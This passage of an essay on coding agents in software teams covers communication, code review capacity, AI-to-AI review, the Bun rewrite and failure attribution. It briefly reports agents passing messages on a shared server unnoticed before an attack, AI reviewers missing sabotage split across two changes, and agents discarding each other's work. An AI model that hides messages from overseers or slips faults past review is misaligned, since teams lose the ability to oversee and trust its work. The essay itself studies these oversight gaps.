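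The success of human pairs on *CooperBench* suggests that a person could help. Ruth might notice that an agent's reported default contradicts what she asked for, or decide which of two rules is right. She could also fail as the agents did, by reading an agent's plan and then working as if it didn't exist. Human teams have interfaces without owners too. Ruth and Karel's fault could have happened without an agent, because all it required was a rule that only one of them knew.

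Of the failures in these experiments, this kind probably carries over best to mixed teams. In the NP-Bench test, the second agent couldn't tell from its own copy that the invoices had changed to cents. A stronger model or a human developer with the same copy couldn't have told either. Whoever changed the field had to make sure the new format reached everyone who used it.

Agents' speed makes this harder when they work with people. In the May 2026 tests, GPT-5.5 typically finished a *CooperBench* task in about four minutes. If Ruth is at lunch when Karel's agent asks her how to handle an empty date, the agent has to guess or wait much longer than the task takes. A warning from Ruth could also arrive after the agent has written the page. Teams can avoid some of this by settling interfaces before they start an agent, as long as they know which questions to settle.

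An interface also needs an owner for longer than most agents' sessions last. Karel's agent might agree on an interface, but its session will be over when Ruth needs to change the interface a month later. Karel can take over as owner if he knows what his agent agreed to.

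## What agents do to communication between people

Before he had an agent, Karel might have asked Ruth how her renewal function works. Now he can ask the agent, which reads the function and explains it in seconds. But Ruth doesn't find out that he is building a page on her function, so she has no reason to mention the rule about reserved books. If developers often ask an agent instead of each other, a team will talk less even though its code needs as much coordination as before.

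Agents could also reduce the need to talk. If Karel can build both the function and the page with an agent's help, he doesn't have to agree on an interface with anybody.

Developers talk to each other less when they ask agents instead of colleagues, and also when agents let a smaller team do the same work, but the first change adds coordination gaps while the second can remove them. Suppose each of five developers depends on the work of the other four, which makes 10 coordination requirements, one for each pair. If the team meets 8 of them, its congruence is 0.8 and it has two gaps. If the developers start asking agents instead of each other and meet only 4 requirements, congruence falls to 0.4 and there are six gaps. If three of them use agents to do the work of all five, only 3 requirements remain, and they can meet all of them with less talk than before. A manager can't tell which change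 has happened from a drop in team chat alone.

### Asking the agent first

At Lucent, Herbsleb and colleagues concluded that regular informal conversation brings out "unknown unknowns", the key facts that people don't know they lack. An agent's answer is a poor substitute here because it usually covers only what the developer asked and what the code contains.

The consultant Sarah Wells has watched developers discuss with an agent what they might previously have talked over with a teammate, according to LeadDev's *AI-coding agents kill team collaboration* (2026), a news article for engineering managers. She worries most about junior engineers, who may not be able to tell when an agent's suggestion is wrong.

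The article's headline is based mainly on Raida and Hou's 2026 study, *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*. They analysed 25,264 closed pull requests by Copilot, Codex and Claude Code, dated May to July 2025, from 2,361 repositories in AIDev's curated subset. In 78.9% of them, the same person both reviewed the change and committed code to it. (The paper gives the count as 19,488, but that is 77.1% of the total.) In another 9.8%, one person reviewed the agent's work and no person committed code. Two or more people took part in the remaining 11.3%, or about one in nine, which LeadDev gives as one in eight.

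These figures don't show that agents reduced collaboration, because the study didn't compare agents' pull requests with people's, or look at the same projects before they used agents. Two other studies compared agents' pull requests with people's and found little difference. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found only negligibly more contributors on agents' pull requests. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared both kinds within the same repositories. There, 30.8% of people's pull requests had a visible review by a person, compared with 30.1% of agents' (calculated from the study's figures), so most pull requests of both kinds had no visible human review.

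The 78.9% probably also overstates how often people edited the agent's code. Raida and Hou counted a commit as human unless its author, committer or message contained a term such as "codex" or "bot", so an agent's commit under the launcher's name could count as the launcher's own. In a similar sample, described below, people added commits to only about a quarter of the agents' merged pull requests.

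LeadDev also reports that in 70% of the projects, fewer than one in five contributors took part in agents' pull requests. But the study counted everyone who had ever committed to a project's main branch as a contributor. If 100 people have contributed over ten years and five are still active, the share can't go much above 5%, even if all five use agents every day.

The clearest difference is that people write more of their review comments as commands to an agent. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, such commands made up 25.9% of people's review comments on agents' pull requests, compared with 1.6% on people's pull requests. Colleagues can read these commands but learn little from them about what a teammate is planning. *Humans Integrate, Agents Fix* (2026) found that other GitHub discussions linked to agents' pull requests less often than to people's. Such links help developers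 notice that two changes are related.

None of these counts covers private chat or conversations at somebody's desk, where most of the substitution would take place.

### Core and peripheral developers

The risk of replacing a colleague with an agent also depends on what the developer already knows. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) compared core developers, who had written or reviewed the largest shares of their projects' pull requests, with all other developers, whom they called peripheral. The sample contains 9,427 closed pull requests by agents, up to August 2025.

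| | Core | Peripheral |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 390 | 1,311 |
| Agent pull requests per developer, median | 2 | 2 |
| Agent pull requests per developer, mean | 3.73 | 6.08 |
| Merged pull requests that a person modified first | 28.3% | 23.5% |
| Merged without any automatic checks | 11.2% | 19.1% |

The typical developer in each group used agents equally often. The higher mean for peripheral developers comes from a small number of heavy users.

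Core developers used agents most often for documentation and tests, which made up 42.7% of their merged agent pull requests. Peripheral developers split theirs almost evenly among documentation, tests, bug fixes and new features, with just under a fifth in each. The difference is only a few percentage points, but it is unhelpful because a bug fix or new feature is more likely than a documentation change to alter behaviour that other code relies on, and peripheral developers are less likely to know whose code that is.

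They are not necessarily outsiders, though. For about 93% of the merged pull requests, the same developer had assigned the task to the agent and merged the result, so most of these people had permission to change the project. The researchers also excluded the newest contributors, those who had opened no pull requests before 2025.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 67.5% of the people who started AI-assisted pull requests had no previous ownership of the project's code, while the most active contributors also used AI heavily. Newcomers lose more than experienced maintainers when they skip a conversation with a colleague. A maintainer may already know what the colleague would have said, but a newcomer also misses the chance to learn whom to ask next time.

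### What 152 developers reported

In *When AI Joins the Team!*, Annunziata, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) asked 152 software professionals who use AI tools about their work with AI, their contact with colleagues, and problems on their teams. They divided the questions about AI and colleagues into expertise and coordination, based on the idea of transactive memory (knowing who knows what).

For expertise, respondents rated how well they knew which tasks to give an AI tool and where their own knowledge exceeded the tool's. They also reported how often they shared knowledge with colleagues or asked them for technical help. For coordination, they rated how well AI fitted into their work and how often they communicated with their team.

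The researchers then estimated how strongly each answer was associated with five kinds of problem. Each number below is the change in a problem's score, in standard deviations, when AI use or contact with colleagues increases by one standard deviation. A negative number means fewer problems.

| Problem | Area | Association with AI use | Association with contact between colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
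| Knowledge stays with a few people | Expertise | −0.16 (not significant) | −0.24 |
| Skills and working styles clash | Expertise | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.23 |
| Information is incomplete or poorly documented | Expertise | −0.19 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Communication stays within subgroups | Coordination | −0.41 | −0.39 |
| Discussions are slow or get little participation | Coordination | −0.21 | −0.27 |

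AI use also had a weak positive association (about 0.25) with contact between colleagues about expertise, but no significant association with contact about coordination. On average, the developers who used AI with the most judgement also exchanged more knowledge with colleagues, though the association accounts for only about 6% of the variation in contact.

Annunziata and colleagues conclude that careful use of AI is associated with fewer knowledge problems because it goes with more contact between colleagues. For knowledge that stays with a few people, the strength of this indirect path is the product of its two steps, 0.252 × −0.235, or about −0.06 (p = 0.121). None of the five indirect paths was statistically significant at the 5% level, so the survey doesn't establish this explanation.

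The survey can't show that AI caused more contact or fewer problems. Everyone answered only once, so it can't rule out that good communication made it easier for teams to adopt AI sensibly, or that good management produced both. The same people rated their AI use and their teams, so someone who was generally satisfied might have given favourable answers about everything.

The expertise questions also measured judgement rather than amount of use. A developer who consults AI all day and understands its limits could get the same score as one who consults it twice a week. Every respondent used AI tools, so the survey can't compare them with people who don't. The scales for judgement and knowledge sharing were rather unreliable. Their Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer related questions, was between 0.38 and 0.52, while researchers usually look for at least 0.70. Short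 scales tend to score low on this measure, but the exact sizes of the associations are still uncertain.

A minority of respondents said in their own words that people talked less. One wrote that "most of us reach for the AI first before a teammate", and another said that AI had reduced the need to ask for help with bugs. Others reported that the team talked as much as before, or that colleagues' questions had become more specific because AI answered the general ones. One said that people had become more independent but also needed to communicate more to organise their work.

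The positive association between careful AI use and conversation is consistent with the decline that people noticed. Suppose a developer who uses AI carefully goes from 20 conversations a week to 10, while a less careful colleague goes from 12 to 6. Both now talk half as much, but the careful developer still talks more, so a survey taken afterwards would find a positive association.

A company could measure the decline directly by giving agents to randomly chosen teams first and to the rest a few months later. Researchers could then compare how much the two groups talked during those months and how often their changes failed when combined.

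### One engineer and sixty-four agents

The case for needing fewer conversations starts with older evidence on team size. At Lucent, work that involved more people took much longer, and this explained the delay on projects spread across several sites. Herbsleb reports almost exactly the same delay in two separate parts of the company and in a survey of its developers. If an agent lets one person finish work that would otherwise need three, the team might avoid some of that delay. The Lucent data are observational, so they can't confirm this.

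There was little sign in mid-2025 that individuals with agents were replacing whole teams. Raida and Hou compared the projects with an industry estimate that a developer opens 36 pull requests in three months. Only 25 of the 2,361 projects had more than 36 agent pull requests per person involved. Models have improved a lot since then, and a rewrite in May 2026 shows what one person could do with newer ones.

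*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript and TypeScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Sumner, Bun's creator, estimated that a small team would need a year to rewrite it. He did it in 11 days using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how common patterns in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the results down as a guide. Agents then recorded how long the program needed to keep each piece of data in memory, which Rust requires programmers to make explicit. Sumner read both documents and tried the process on 3 of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest.

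The agents began interfering with one another within about two minutes. They shared one copy of the repository, and some ran Git commands that set aside or discarded unfinished changes. Sumner banned those commands and divided the work among four copies of the repository, with 16 agents in each. One agent translated each file, two others looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections. Sumner watched the output, and when something went wrong, he usually changed the agents' instructions instead of fixing the code by hand.

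Most of the questions the 64 agents might have asked one another already had answers, so the 2,016 possible pairs didn't each need to have a conversation. If an agent was unsure what a function should do, it could read the Zig version. The agents could also divide the new program into the same files as the old one, with the same interfaces between them. Bun's tests, which make about a million individual checks, are written in TypeScript and didn't depend on the language of the program they tested, so they worked on the new version too.

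Sumner also knew the program unusually well because he had written its first version alone in a year. He kept the original structure partly so that the rest of the team could still maintain the code. A developer who knew where to find something in the Zig version could look in the corresponding place in the Rust version.

Sumner reports that versions of Claude Code released since 17 June run on the new Bun, and that hardly anyone noticed the change. Willison (2026) found supporting evidence in his own copy of Claude Code, which contained a Bun version number that had not yet been officially released.

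This is strong evidence that one person with agents can do a very large task that would normally take a team, but much weaker evidence about ordinary development, where people have to decide what the program should do. Sumner also works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, and people are more likely to publish accounts of successful rewrites.

The library could probably translate Ruth's renewal function into another language in the same way, because the new function has to return the same date as the old one for every loan. The rule about reserved books has no earlier version to copy, so someone has to decide what readers should see when they can't renew a book, and everyone whose code displays the date has to hear about the decision.

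### What decides the effect

Neither the survey nor the GitHub studies tested when agents remove the need to talk and when they only hide it. But the cases point to several conditions that are likely to matter:

| Condition | Agents reduce the need to talk | The need remains but people may talk less |
|---|---|---|
| What the code should do | An existing program or thorough tests settle it | People are still deciding |
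| Division of work | One person takes over both sides of an interface | Everyone gets an agent, but the code is divided as before |
| The launcher's knowledge | The launcher knows the main constraints | Colleagues know constraints that nobody has written down |
| Related work | Little else changes during the task | Colleagues are changing or planning to change connected code |

Many companies will give every developer an agent without changing who is responsible for what. A team of five will still have 10 pairs of people who may need to coordinate. If each person makes more changes, these pairs may have more to discuss, but the agents also make those discussions easier to avoid.

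Giving one person more of the code also has a drawback. If Karel takes over both the function and the page, he and Ruth no longer have to agree on the date, but when he goes on holiday, there may be nobody else who understands how renewals work. His agent can explain the code to Ruth, but it can't explain a promise he made to the librarians last week.

Teams don't need to preserve every question that developers used to ask each other. Developers probably lose very little by asking an agent how to format a date. Wells sensibly suggests reserving discussions between people for design, architecture and risk. But Karel's question about the renewal function would have looked routine, and it was a chance for Ruth to mention the new rule.

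Annunziata and colleagues propose that when an AI tool answers a question about a piece of code, it should also show which colleague has worked on that code. When Karel asked how renewals work, the agent could explain the function and add that Ruth had changed it recently. Herbsleb's group built an earlier tool on the same principle at Lucent. It estimated people's expertise from the number of changes they had made. Newer and smaller sites tended to use it to find experts.

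That estimate becomes less reliable when agents write the code. If Karel's agent builds the page under his name, the history will point to Karel as the expert, even if he has never read the code. A colleague with a question might then go to Karel, who would have to ask his agent.

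## Reviewing changes one at a time

If Karel hasn't read the code his agent wrote, somebody else needs to read it before it enters the program. On most teams this happens in code review, the main way people oversee agents' work. But a reviewer normally looks at one pull request at a time, so review can fail when there are too many pull requests to read, when the reviewer doesn't know enough about the surrounding code, or when a fault appears only after two sound changes are combined.

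### How many changes get a review

Russo found that 39.7% of agents' pull requests in AIDev's curated subset received a review or comment from an account other than the author's. Only 24.2% received a formal review, in which someone uses GitHub's review form to comment, approve the change or ask for corrections.

These figures are only a rough guide to human oversight, because the other account may belong to a bot. The 39.7% also depends on which account opened the pull request. A comment from the developer who launched the agent counts if Copilot opened the pull request from its bot account, but not if Codex opened it under the developer's name. The data end in July 2025.

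The study discussed earlier, which compared pull requests within the same repositories, found that agents' and people's pull requests received human reviews about equally often. But in the repositories Russo compared, 9.6% of agents' pull requests merged within two minutes without any recorded review or comment, versus 2.9% of people's. Two minutes is too short to study a substantial change, so either somebody had checked the code before the pull request opened or nobody had checked it.

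Pull request records can't show whether someone reviewed a change before opening the request. Suppose Karel reads the renewal page in his conversation with the agent, has the agent correct it twice, then opens a pull request and merges it a minute later. The pull request has no comments, so it looks the same as one for a change he never read. Zed's Delta has this kind of review built in. As Treude and Baltes describe it, a reviewer can open a side conversation with its own copy of the files, ask the agent to explain or revise a change, and attach comments to the code, all without creating a pull request on GitHub.

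Some companies now save agents' conversations alongside the code, which would help researchers count such reviews. None of the documents Treude and Baltes examined reports testing whether these records also help reviewers find defects.

Reading the code in his own conversation is a real check, but it doesn't give Karel a second opinion. He wouldn't know about the reserved books even if he read the code on GitHub instead. Many reviews on GitHub have the same weakness. In 79% of the agent pull requests that Raida and Hou examined, the reviewer had also committed code to the change.

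### More changes than reviewers

The clearest measurements of review capacity come from one software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked developers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

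| | Before the target | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 100 | about 310 |
| Developers acting as reviewers, relative to early 2025 | 100 | about 150 |
| Pull requests with a human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Although the share of pull requests that people reviewed fell, they reviewed more than twice as many at the end as at the start. The number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. For every 100 pull requests at the start, people reviewed 89 and left 11. By the end, that 100 had grown to about 310, of which people reviewed about 211 and left 99.

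Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while silent approvals roughly doubled. A reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it silently, but that gives the author and the rest of the team nothing to learn from.

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The same result is weaker evidence about coordination, because developers often fix a mismatch between two changes by adding code instead of undoing either one. The company also had many new repositories and no limit on AI spending, so other companies may have seen different results.

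Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) covers many more companies, with data from 22,000 developers on more than 4,000 teams. Faros, which sells software for analysing engineering work, compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. Median time in review was 441.5% higher in the high-use quarters, or about 5.4 times as long. Merges without any review, by a person or an agent, were 31.3% higher.

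Neither increase can be attributed to AI alone. AI use has grown over time, so the high-use quarters will mostly be the later ones, and the comparison also includes the effects of anything else that changed in those companies. The review time is elapsed time, not time spent reading.

The 31.3% is also hard to interpret because Faros doesn't give the starting level or say whether the increase is in the number of unreviewed merges or in their share. Merges per developer rose 16.2% over the same comparison. If the number of unreviewed merges rose 31.3% and the number of developers stayed the same, the unreviewed share rose by only about 13%. Treude and Baltes add that the figure comes from pull request records, so reviews that moved into agent conversations could account for some of the increase.

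Autonomous agents opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests in Faros's data, so the results mostly describe people submitting code they wrote with AI. That code probably includes work by agents they launched themselves.

Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, also reports that 45% of respondents to a LeadDev survey named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. The survey questioned 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, and 325 of them finished it. Its sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review, so it benefits from the finding that human reviewers are overloaded. Data from He and colleagues, who have no such interest, point the same way.

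In the same survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations relied on coding agents to review code that those agents had written. But 82% said developers manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before it merged, which means many organisations must use both kinds of review.

### What a single diff leaves out

Reviewers can correct an agent's work when they have time to review it. Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, read 60 agent pull requests from AIDev, half of them merged. In all 30 merged ones, a reviewer had given concrete feedback and the agent had revised its work until it met the reviewer's expectations. They chose some of the 60 deliberately, so this isn't a typical rate.

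They also found that changes were less likely to merge if they were large or if their author had rewritten the branch's history during review. Rewriting history can make it hard for reviewers to see what has changed since they last looked.

Reviewers usually work from a diff, a display of the lines a change adds and removes. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that they may easily spot an obvious mistake in those lines, but that a change can also break a module the diff doesn't show. For example, the diff for Ruth's change shows that her function can now return no date and includes a correct test for the new behaviour, but it contains no mention of Karel's page.

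In LeadDev's survey, only 18% of respondents said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the architecture and how far a fault could spread. 58% said reviewers understood the intent of AI-generated code but not every detail, and 11% said reviewers mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests.

A survey by Undo, which sells tools for understanding faulty programs, gives a similar impression. In it, 300 engineering leaders estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reached production before the team fully understood it (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *AI code causes real world production outages*). Few teams have ever fully understood all their human-written code either, so without a comparable figure for that code, the 35% doesn't show how much AI has changed.

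Some of the missing context is in the repository. In change impact analysis, a reviewer or a program starts from the changed code and looks for other code it could affect. A search for callers of Ruth's function would find Karel's page if the page had already been merged. If the page was still in an open pull request, the main version would contain no caller, and the analysis would find nothing wrong.

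### Basecamp 5

The company 37signals had this problem on a larger scale while building Basecamp 5, the latest version of its project management software. David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web framework Ruby on Rails, is its co-owner and chief technology officer. Russell (2026), in *On Rails*, dates the release to June 2026 and mentions that designers and product managers at the company were working directly in the code.

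In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for DHH*), Hansson said that in the final stretch of the project, from about February, the company thought agents had become good enough for designers to do the programming. The designers knew which features they wanted, and agents wrote the code. The resulting pull requests "individually perhaps could have been justified for a hot moment", he said, but "taken all together, destroyed the architecture of the system". Programmers then repaired the structure by hand.

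Hansson's own explanation is largely that the models were too weak. He ended the story with "that was February, by the way. Things are quite different now." Asked about the lesson, he added that a person still had to be a programmer to build this way on a large existing system without losing its architecture.

Jared Smith, who wrote about Hansson's later conference talk on the subject, argues that a stronger model wouldn't fix the real failure, "which is that nobody owned the aggregate". Smith is quoted in *37signals' Basecamp 5 Passed Every Pull Request Review, Then Broke* (2026), an article that its publisher, Pipeline Mag, labels as AI-generated. The headline goes further than Hansson did in the interview, where he said that each change could perhaps have been justified, not that each had passed a review.

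Both explanations are plausible, and an example from the article helps distinguish them. Two designers, a week apart, each ask an agent for a feature that sends notifications. The agents write nearly identical helper functions in different places, so the next developer finds two patterns to copy. If the first helper had already been merged, a better agent could have found and reused it, which supports Hansson's explanation. But if both agents were working at the same time, neither could have found the other's helper in the main version, however capable it was. Somebody would have had to know that both features were under way.

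Hansson's more recent work leaves the question open. He said agents had written all the code for the latest version of his operating system, Omarchy, in the last two months of work on it. He had "reviewed the shape of all of it" and read individual lines only where they were critical. The project had both newer models and one person overseeing the whole design, and either could explain why it went better. In the same interview, he said Basecamp and the company's email service had proved "surprisingly tricky" to speed up fully with agents. Those are large products that a team develops, so better models have probably not removed the whole problem.

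The case is one executive's recollection, and 37signals hasn't published the pull requests. A company could test the two explanations by having teams build the same features with older or newer models, and with or without a person responsible for the whole design.

### What the overseer of several agents needs to see

Suppose three changes to the library's program are under way. Ruth is changing her function so that it sometimes returns no date, one agent is building the renewal page, and another is rewriting the reminder letters. A reviewer could approve all three changes and still leave the renewal page broken.

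They would need to know which changes are in progress, because the page isn't in the main version yet. The list of open pull requests shows some of these changes, but not Ruth's unfinished work on her own computer or the work of any agent that hasn't opened a pull request.

The overseer would also need to know which interfaces those changes share. The function and the page are in different files, so checking for files that both changes edit would find nothing. Searching all the unfinished code for calls to the function would find the page. If the letters read the date from a database instead of calling the function, the overseer would have to look at which files have changed together in the past.

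Once reviewers find a shared interface, they need to know who owns it, because somebody has to decide whether it allows an empty date. GitHub lets a project keep a CODEOWNERS file that names reviewers for particular files. But an interface has code on both sides, and the file may name Ruth for one side and Karel for the other without giving either the authority to decide.

Finally, they need to know where assumptions differ. Ruth assumes the date may be missing, while the agent building the page assumes it will always be there. Such differences are the hardest part to get from the records, because people and agents seldom write down assumptions they don't realise they are making. Asking every author what the function may return would reveal the difference, as would a test that runs the page with a reserved book.

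Taking these steps in order keeps the work manageable. Ten changes in progress make 45 pairs, too many to discuss one by one. If only four of the ten use the renewal function, six pairs remain, and asking the four authors the same question covers all six.

GitHub's records are poorly suited to detecting interactions between agents. Russo found only two actions in AIDev's curated subset in which one agent visibly acted on another's work. The real number may be much higher, because a comment that an agent posts through a developer's account looks like a person wrote it.

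A team can also review something larger than a pull request. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose that independent auditors choose a finished piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. The work could include hundreds of commits across many pull requests. Each important part needs at least one of them who understands it, but nobody has to understand all of it. If they can't explain the work, development that depends on it stops until they can.

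The proposal is for companies that build advanced AI, and Bodkin and colleagues don't report a trial. Auditors of Basecamp 5 might have asked how notifications work across the whole product, a question that no single pull request would have raised. But the audit would have come after much of the damage, since auditors examine only a sample of the work.

### Agents that review agents

If people can't read all of an agent's code, a team can have a second agent review it. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 2.83 million agent pull requests on public GitHub between January 2024 and April 2026, and found a review by an AI product on 8.8% of them. The true number of AI reviews is higher, because they could count only those that carried a recognisable mark.

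About 84% of the pull requests with an AI review had one from the same product that wrote the code, such as Copilot reviewing its own code. This could be a weakness if the writer and the reviewer tend to make the same mistakes. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb didn't measure how many defects were found by reviews from the same product or from a different one. They also sorted reviews by product, not by model, so a review from a different product may still have used the same model.

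*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how many bugs AI reviewers catch. It traced bugs that people had reported in real projects to the pull requests that introduced them, then asked AI reviewers to examine each pull request with the whole repository available. Across 584 pull requests, the best systems found about a third of the known defects, while Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%.

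The same reviewers would probably find more than a third of all the mistakes in new code, because the benchmark contains only defects that the projects merged despite whatever checks they had.

Adding reviewers helps only if they miss different things. Two reviewers who each find a third of the defects independently will together find 1 − (2/3)², or about 56%, but if they both miss the same defects, they still find only a third. If both see only Ruth's change and the main version of the code, neither can find a conflict with an unmerged page.

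We can learn little about that kind of fault from benchmarks. Pereira and colleagues tied each defect to one pull request, which excludes any defect that arises only when two are combined. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) also presents pull requests one at a time, with up to three levels of context, and scores AI reviewers against the problems that human reviewers had raised. If the human reviewers missed a clash with another change, an AI reviewer gets no credit for finding it. In *CyberDual* (2026), a study of deliberate sabotage, three AI models reviewed two harmless-looking changes and missed the fault divided between them.

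Accidental faults may be easier to find, since nobody is trying to hide them. Researchers could test this with pairs of changes that work separately but fail together. One group of AI reviewers would see each change separately, and another would see both together. If the second group found many more faults, the main limitation would be what reviewers are given to read, which teams could fix without waiting for a better model.

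Using agents as reviewers should help somewhat. A person reviewing Ruth's change is unlikely to read nine other open pull requests first, but an agent could do so in a few minutes. It still couldn't account for the librarians' request until Ruth had written it down somewhere.

### What each method can detect

Besides human and AI review, teams can run integration tests, which check the combined code, or monitor interactions between the people and agents working on it. For example, they can watch for two open changes that use the same interface, or for messages between agents.

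| Method | A bug inside one change | A changed interface that other code relies on | Many changes that damage the architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | Often, if the reviewer has time | If the reviewer knows the other code or looks for it | If somebody regularly looks at the whole design |
| Review by a second agent | Sometimes | If the agent can also see other open changes | Possibly, if somebody asks it to compare many changes |
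| Integration tests | If a test covers the behaviour | If a test runs both sides together and checks the result | Rarely, because the program may still work |
| Monitoring of interactions | No | It can show early that two changes meet, but not which one is wrong | It can show that many changes affect the same area |

Integration tests are the most reliable check when somebody knows what the result should be. A test with the right total would have caught the invoice agents' rounding error, but only somebody who knew the rounding rule could have written it. Integration tests also come late, since both pieces of code must exist before anyone can test them together.

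Monitoring can give a warning before either change is finished. Maddila and colleagues built a tool at Microsoft that did this for human developers, who found most of its warnings useful. But a warning only helps if somebody understands it. Russo reports that in the OpenAI evaluation where agents left messages for one another on a shared server, signs of the message board had appeared weeks before the attack, but nobody recognised their significance until it was too late.

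Because each method misses different faults, a team would do best to save human attention for the cases where tests and agents are weakest. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, recommends that an engineer who owns the area review any change to shared interfaces, payments, permissions or database structure. He told Kerner that most of CodeRabbit's own low-risk changes ship without human review. Gill has a commercial interest in AI review, but the rule is sensible and directs people to faults that don't show in a single diff.

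Such a change is hard to recognise when it arrives. In LeadDev's survey, 68% of respondents said reviewers didn't consistently know which changes needed a closer look. Ruth's change was only a few lines long, included a test, and had nothing to do with payments or permissions. A rule based on size would have let it through, but a rule based on the function's callers would have sent it to Karel.

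## Who answers for an agent's change

Suppose Ruth merges her change without anyone sending it to Karel. The renewal page, which Karel's agent wrote, then goes blank for anyone who tries to renew a reserved book. When the librarians ask who is responsible, they could mean who caused the failure, who could have prevented it, or who must now explain and fix it.

Ruth's merge triggered the failure, but the page broke only because the agent had assumed that a date would always be returned. Ruth could have prevented the failure more easily than anyone else, by telling Karel about the new rule. Karel is the obvious person to repair the page, but he can't explain why the function changed.

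A common rule is that whoever launched the agent is responsible. That gives the librarians somebody to call, but it can put the blame on a person who couldn't have known.

### Many hands and the nearest person

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the general difficulty, which he called the problem of many hands, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is responsible for the result. Thompson rejected both placing all the responsibility on the most senior official and placing it on the group as a whole. Instead, he judged each official separately, by whether that person's acts or omissions helped cause the outcome and whether the person acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance is a poor excuse if the official should have known better.

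Several people can fail this test over the same event, so finding Ruth at fault wouldn't clear Karel. If she had announced the rule at a meeting he attended, he should have passed it on to his agent. If only Ruth and the librarians knew the rule, he has a good excuse.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when a partly automated system has an accident, the blame often falls on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over the system. She compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash, except that the operator protects the technology instead of the people inside. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Much of the blame went to the operators, even though a light in the control room showed only that a valve had received the signal to close, not whether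 it had closed.

Someone who launches an agent can end up in the same position, but usually has more choice than a plant operator. Karel decides whether to start an agent, how many to run, and how much of their work to read. If he starts ten and reads none of their work, he has given up control he could have kept.

### What an account name leaves out

An investigation usually begins with the account that opened the pull request. Copilot and Devin use bot accounts, while Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the account of the person who launched them. Each arrangement omits information an investigator needs.

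| Account | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's bot account | An agent opened the pull request | Who asked for the change, and which of the agent's many sessions produced it |
| The launcher's account | A person who can answer questions | Whether an agent wrote the code, which one, and how much of it the launcher read |

Other records can fill some of these gaps. If a maintainer assigned an issue to Copilot, the issue may name the maintainer, and a commit message may show that Claude Code was used. But an investigator could not find Ruth's conversation with the librarians from any account name.

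It can also be unclear who accepted the change. Russo notes that bots merge some pull requests and automatic rules close others, and that the records don't show which closing events were automatic. A merge is therefore weak evidence that anyone decided the code was ready.

### Tracing a failure through the logs

A team that saves its agents' logs can look for the point where a run went wrong. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether software could do this. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains logs of failures from 127 multi-agent systems, with labels for the agent responsible and the step where it made the decisive mistake. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%.

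Accuracy has since risen considerably. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports results from August 2026 with Claude Opus 5. The table includes the original benchmark paper's step accuracies for comparison, as cited in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026).

| Agent teams in the logs | Right step, 2025 | Right step, August 2026 | Right agent, August 2026 |
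|---|---|---|---|
| Assembled by an algorithm | 25.5% | 55.2% | 71.2% |
| Designed by people | 8.8% | 29.3% | 63.8% |

On the teams that people designed, two older methods found the right step equally often, and one of them, CHIEF, did better at naming the agent (72.4%). The improvement doesn't come only from stronger models. On runs by algorithm-assembled teams, Opus 5 found the right step 55.2% of the time using the graphs and 42.4% of the time using a simpler method that examines the log step by step.

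These tools could save a developer a lot of reading, but they are too unreliable to settle who was at fault. On the teams designed by people, the newest method still names the wrong agent more than a third of the time. Some of the accuracy may also come from guessing. If 20% of the labelled mistakes were at step 2, a program that always answered "step 2" would score 20% without reading anything. *Structural Baselines Matter* therefore reports how much a method improves on a guess based on position alone.

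Many failures also can't be traced to a single step. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) treats the decisive step as the one where a failure becomes unrecoverable, and keeps only runs with a single error. It also excludes one benchmark's single-agent runs because attribution on them is nearly solved. The invoice agents that lost a cent would be hard to label this way, because blaming either one would hide the more useful finding that neither had the whole rounding rule.

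In a mixed team, important steps may also be missing from the log. Even perfect software couldn't identify Ruth's silence as the cause if it had only the log from Karel's agent.

### What open-source projects demand of a person

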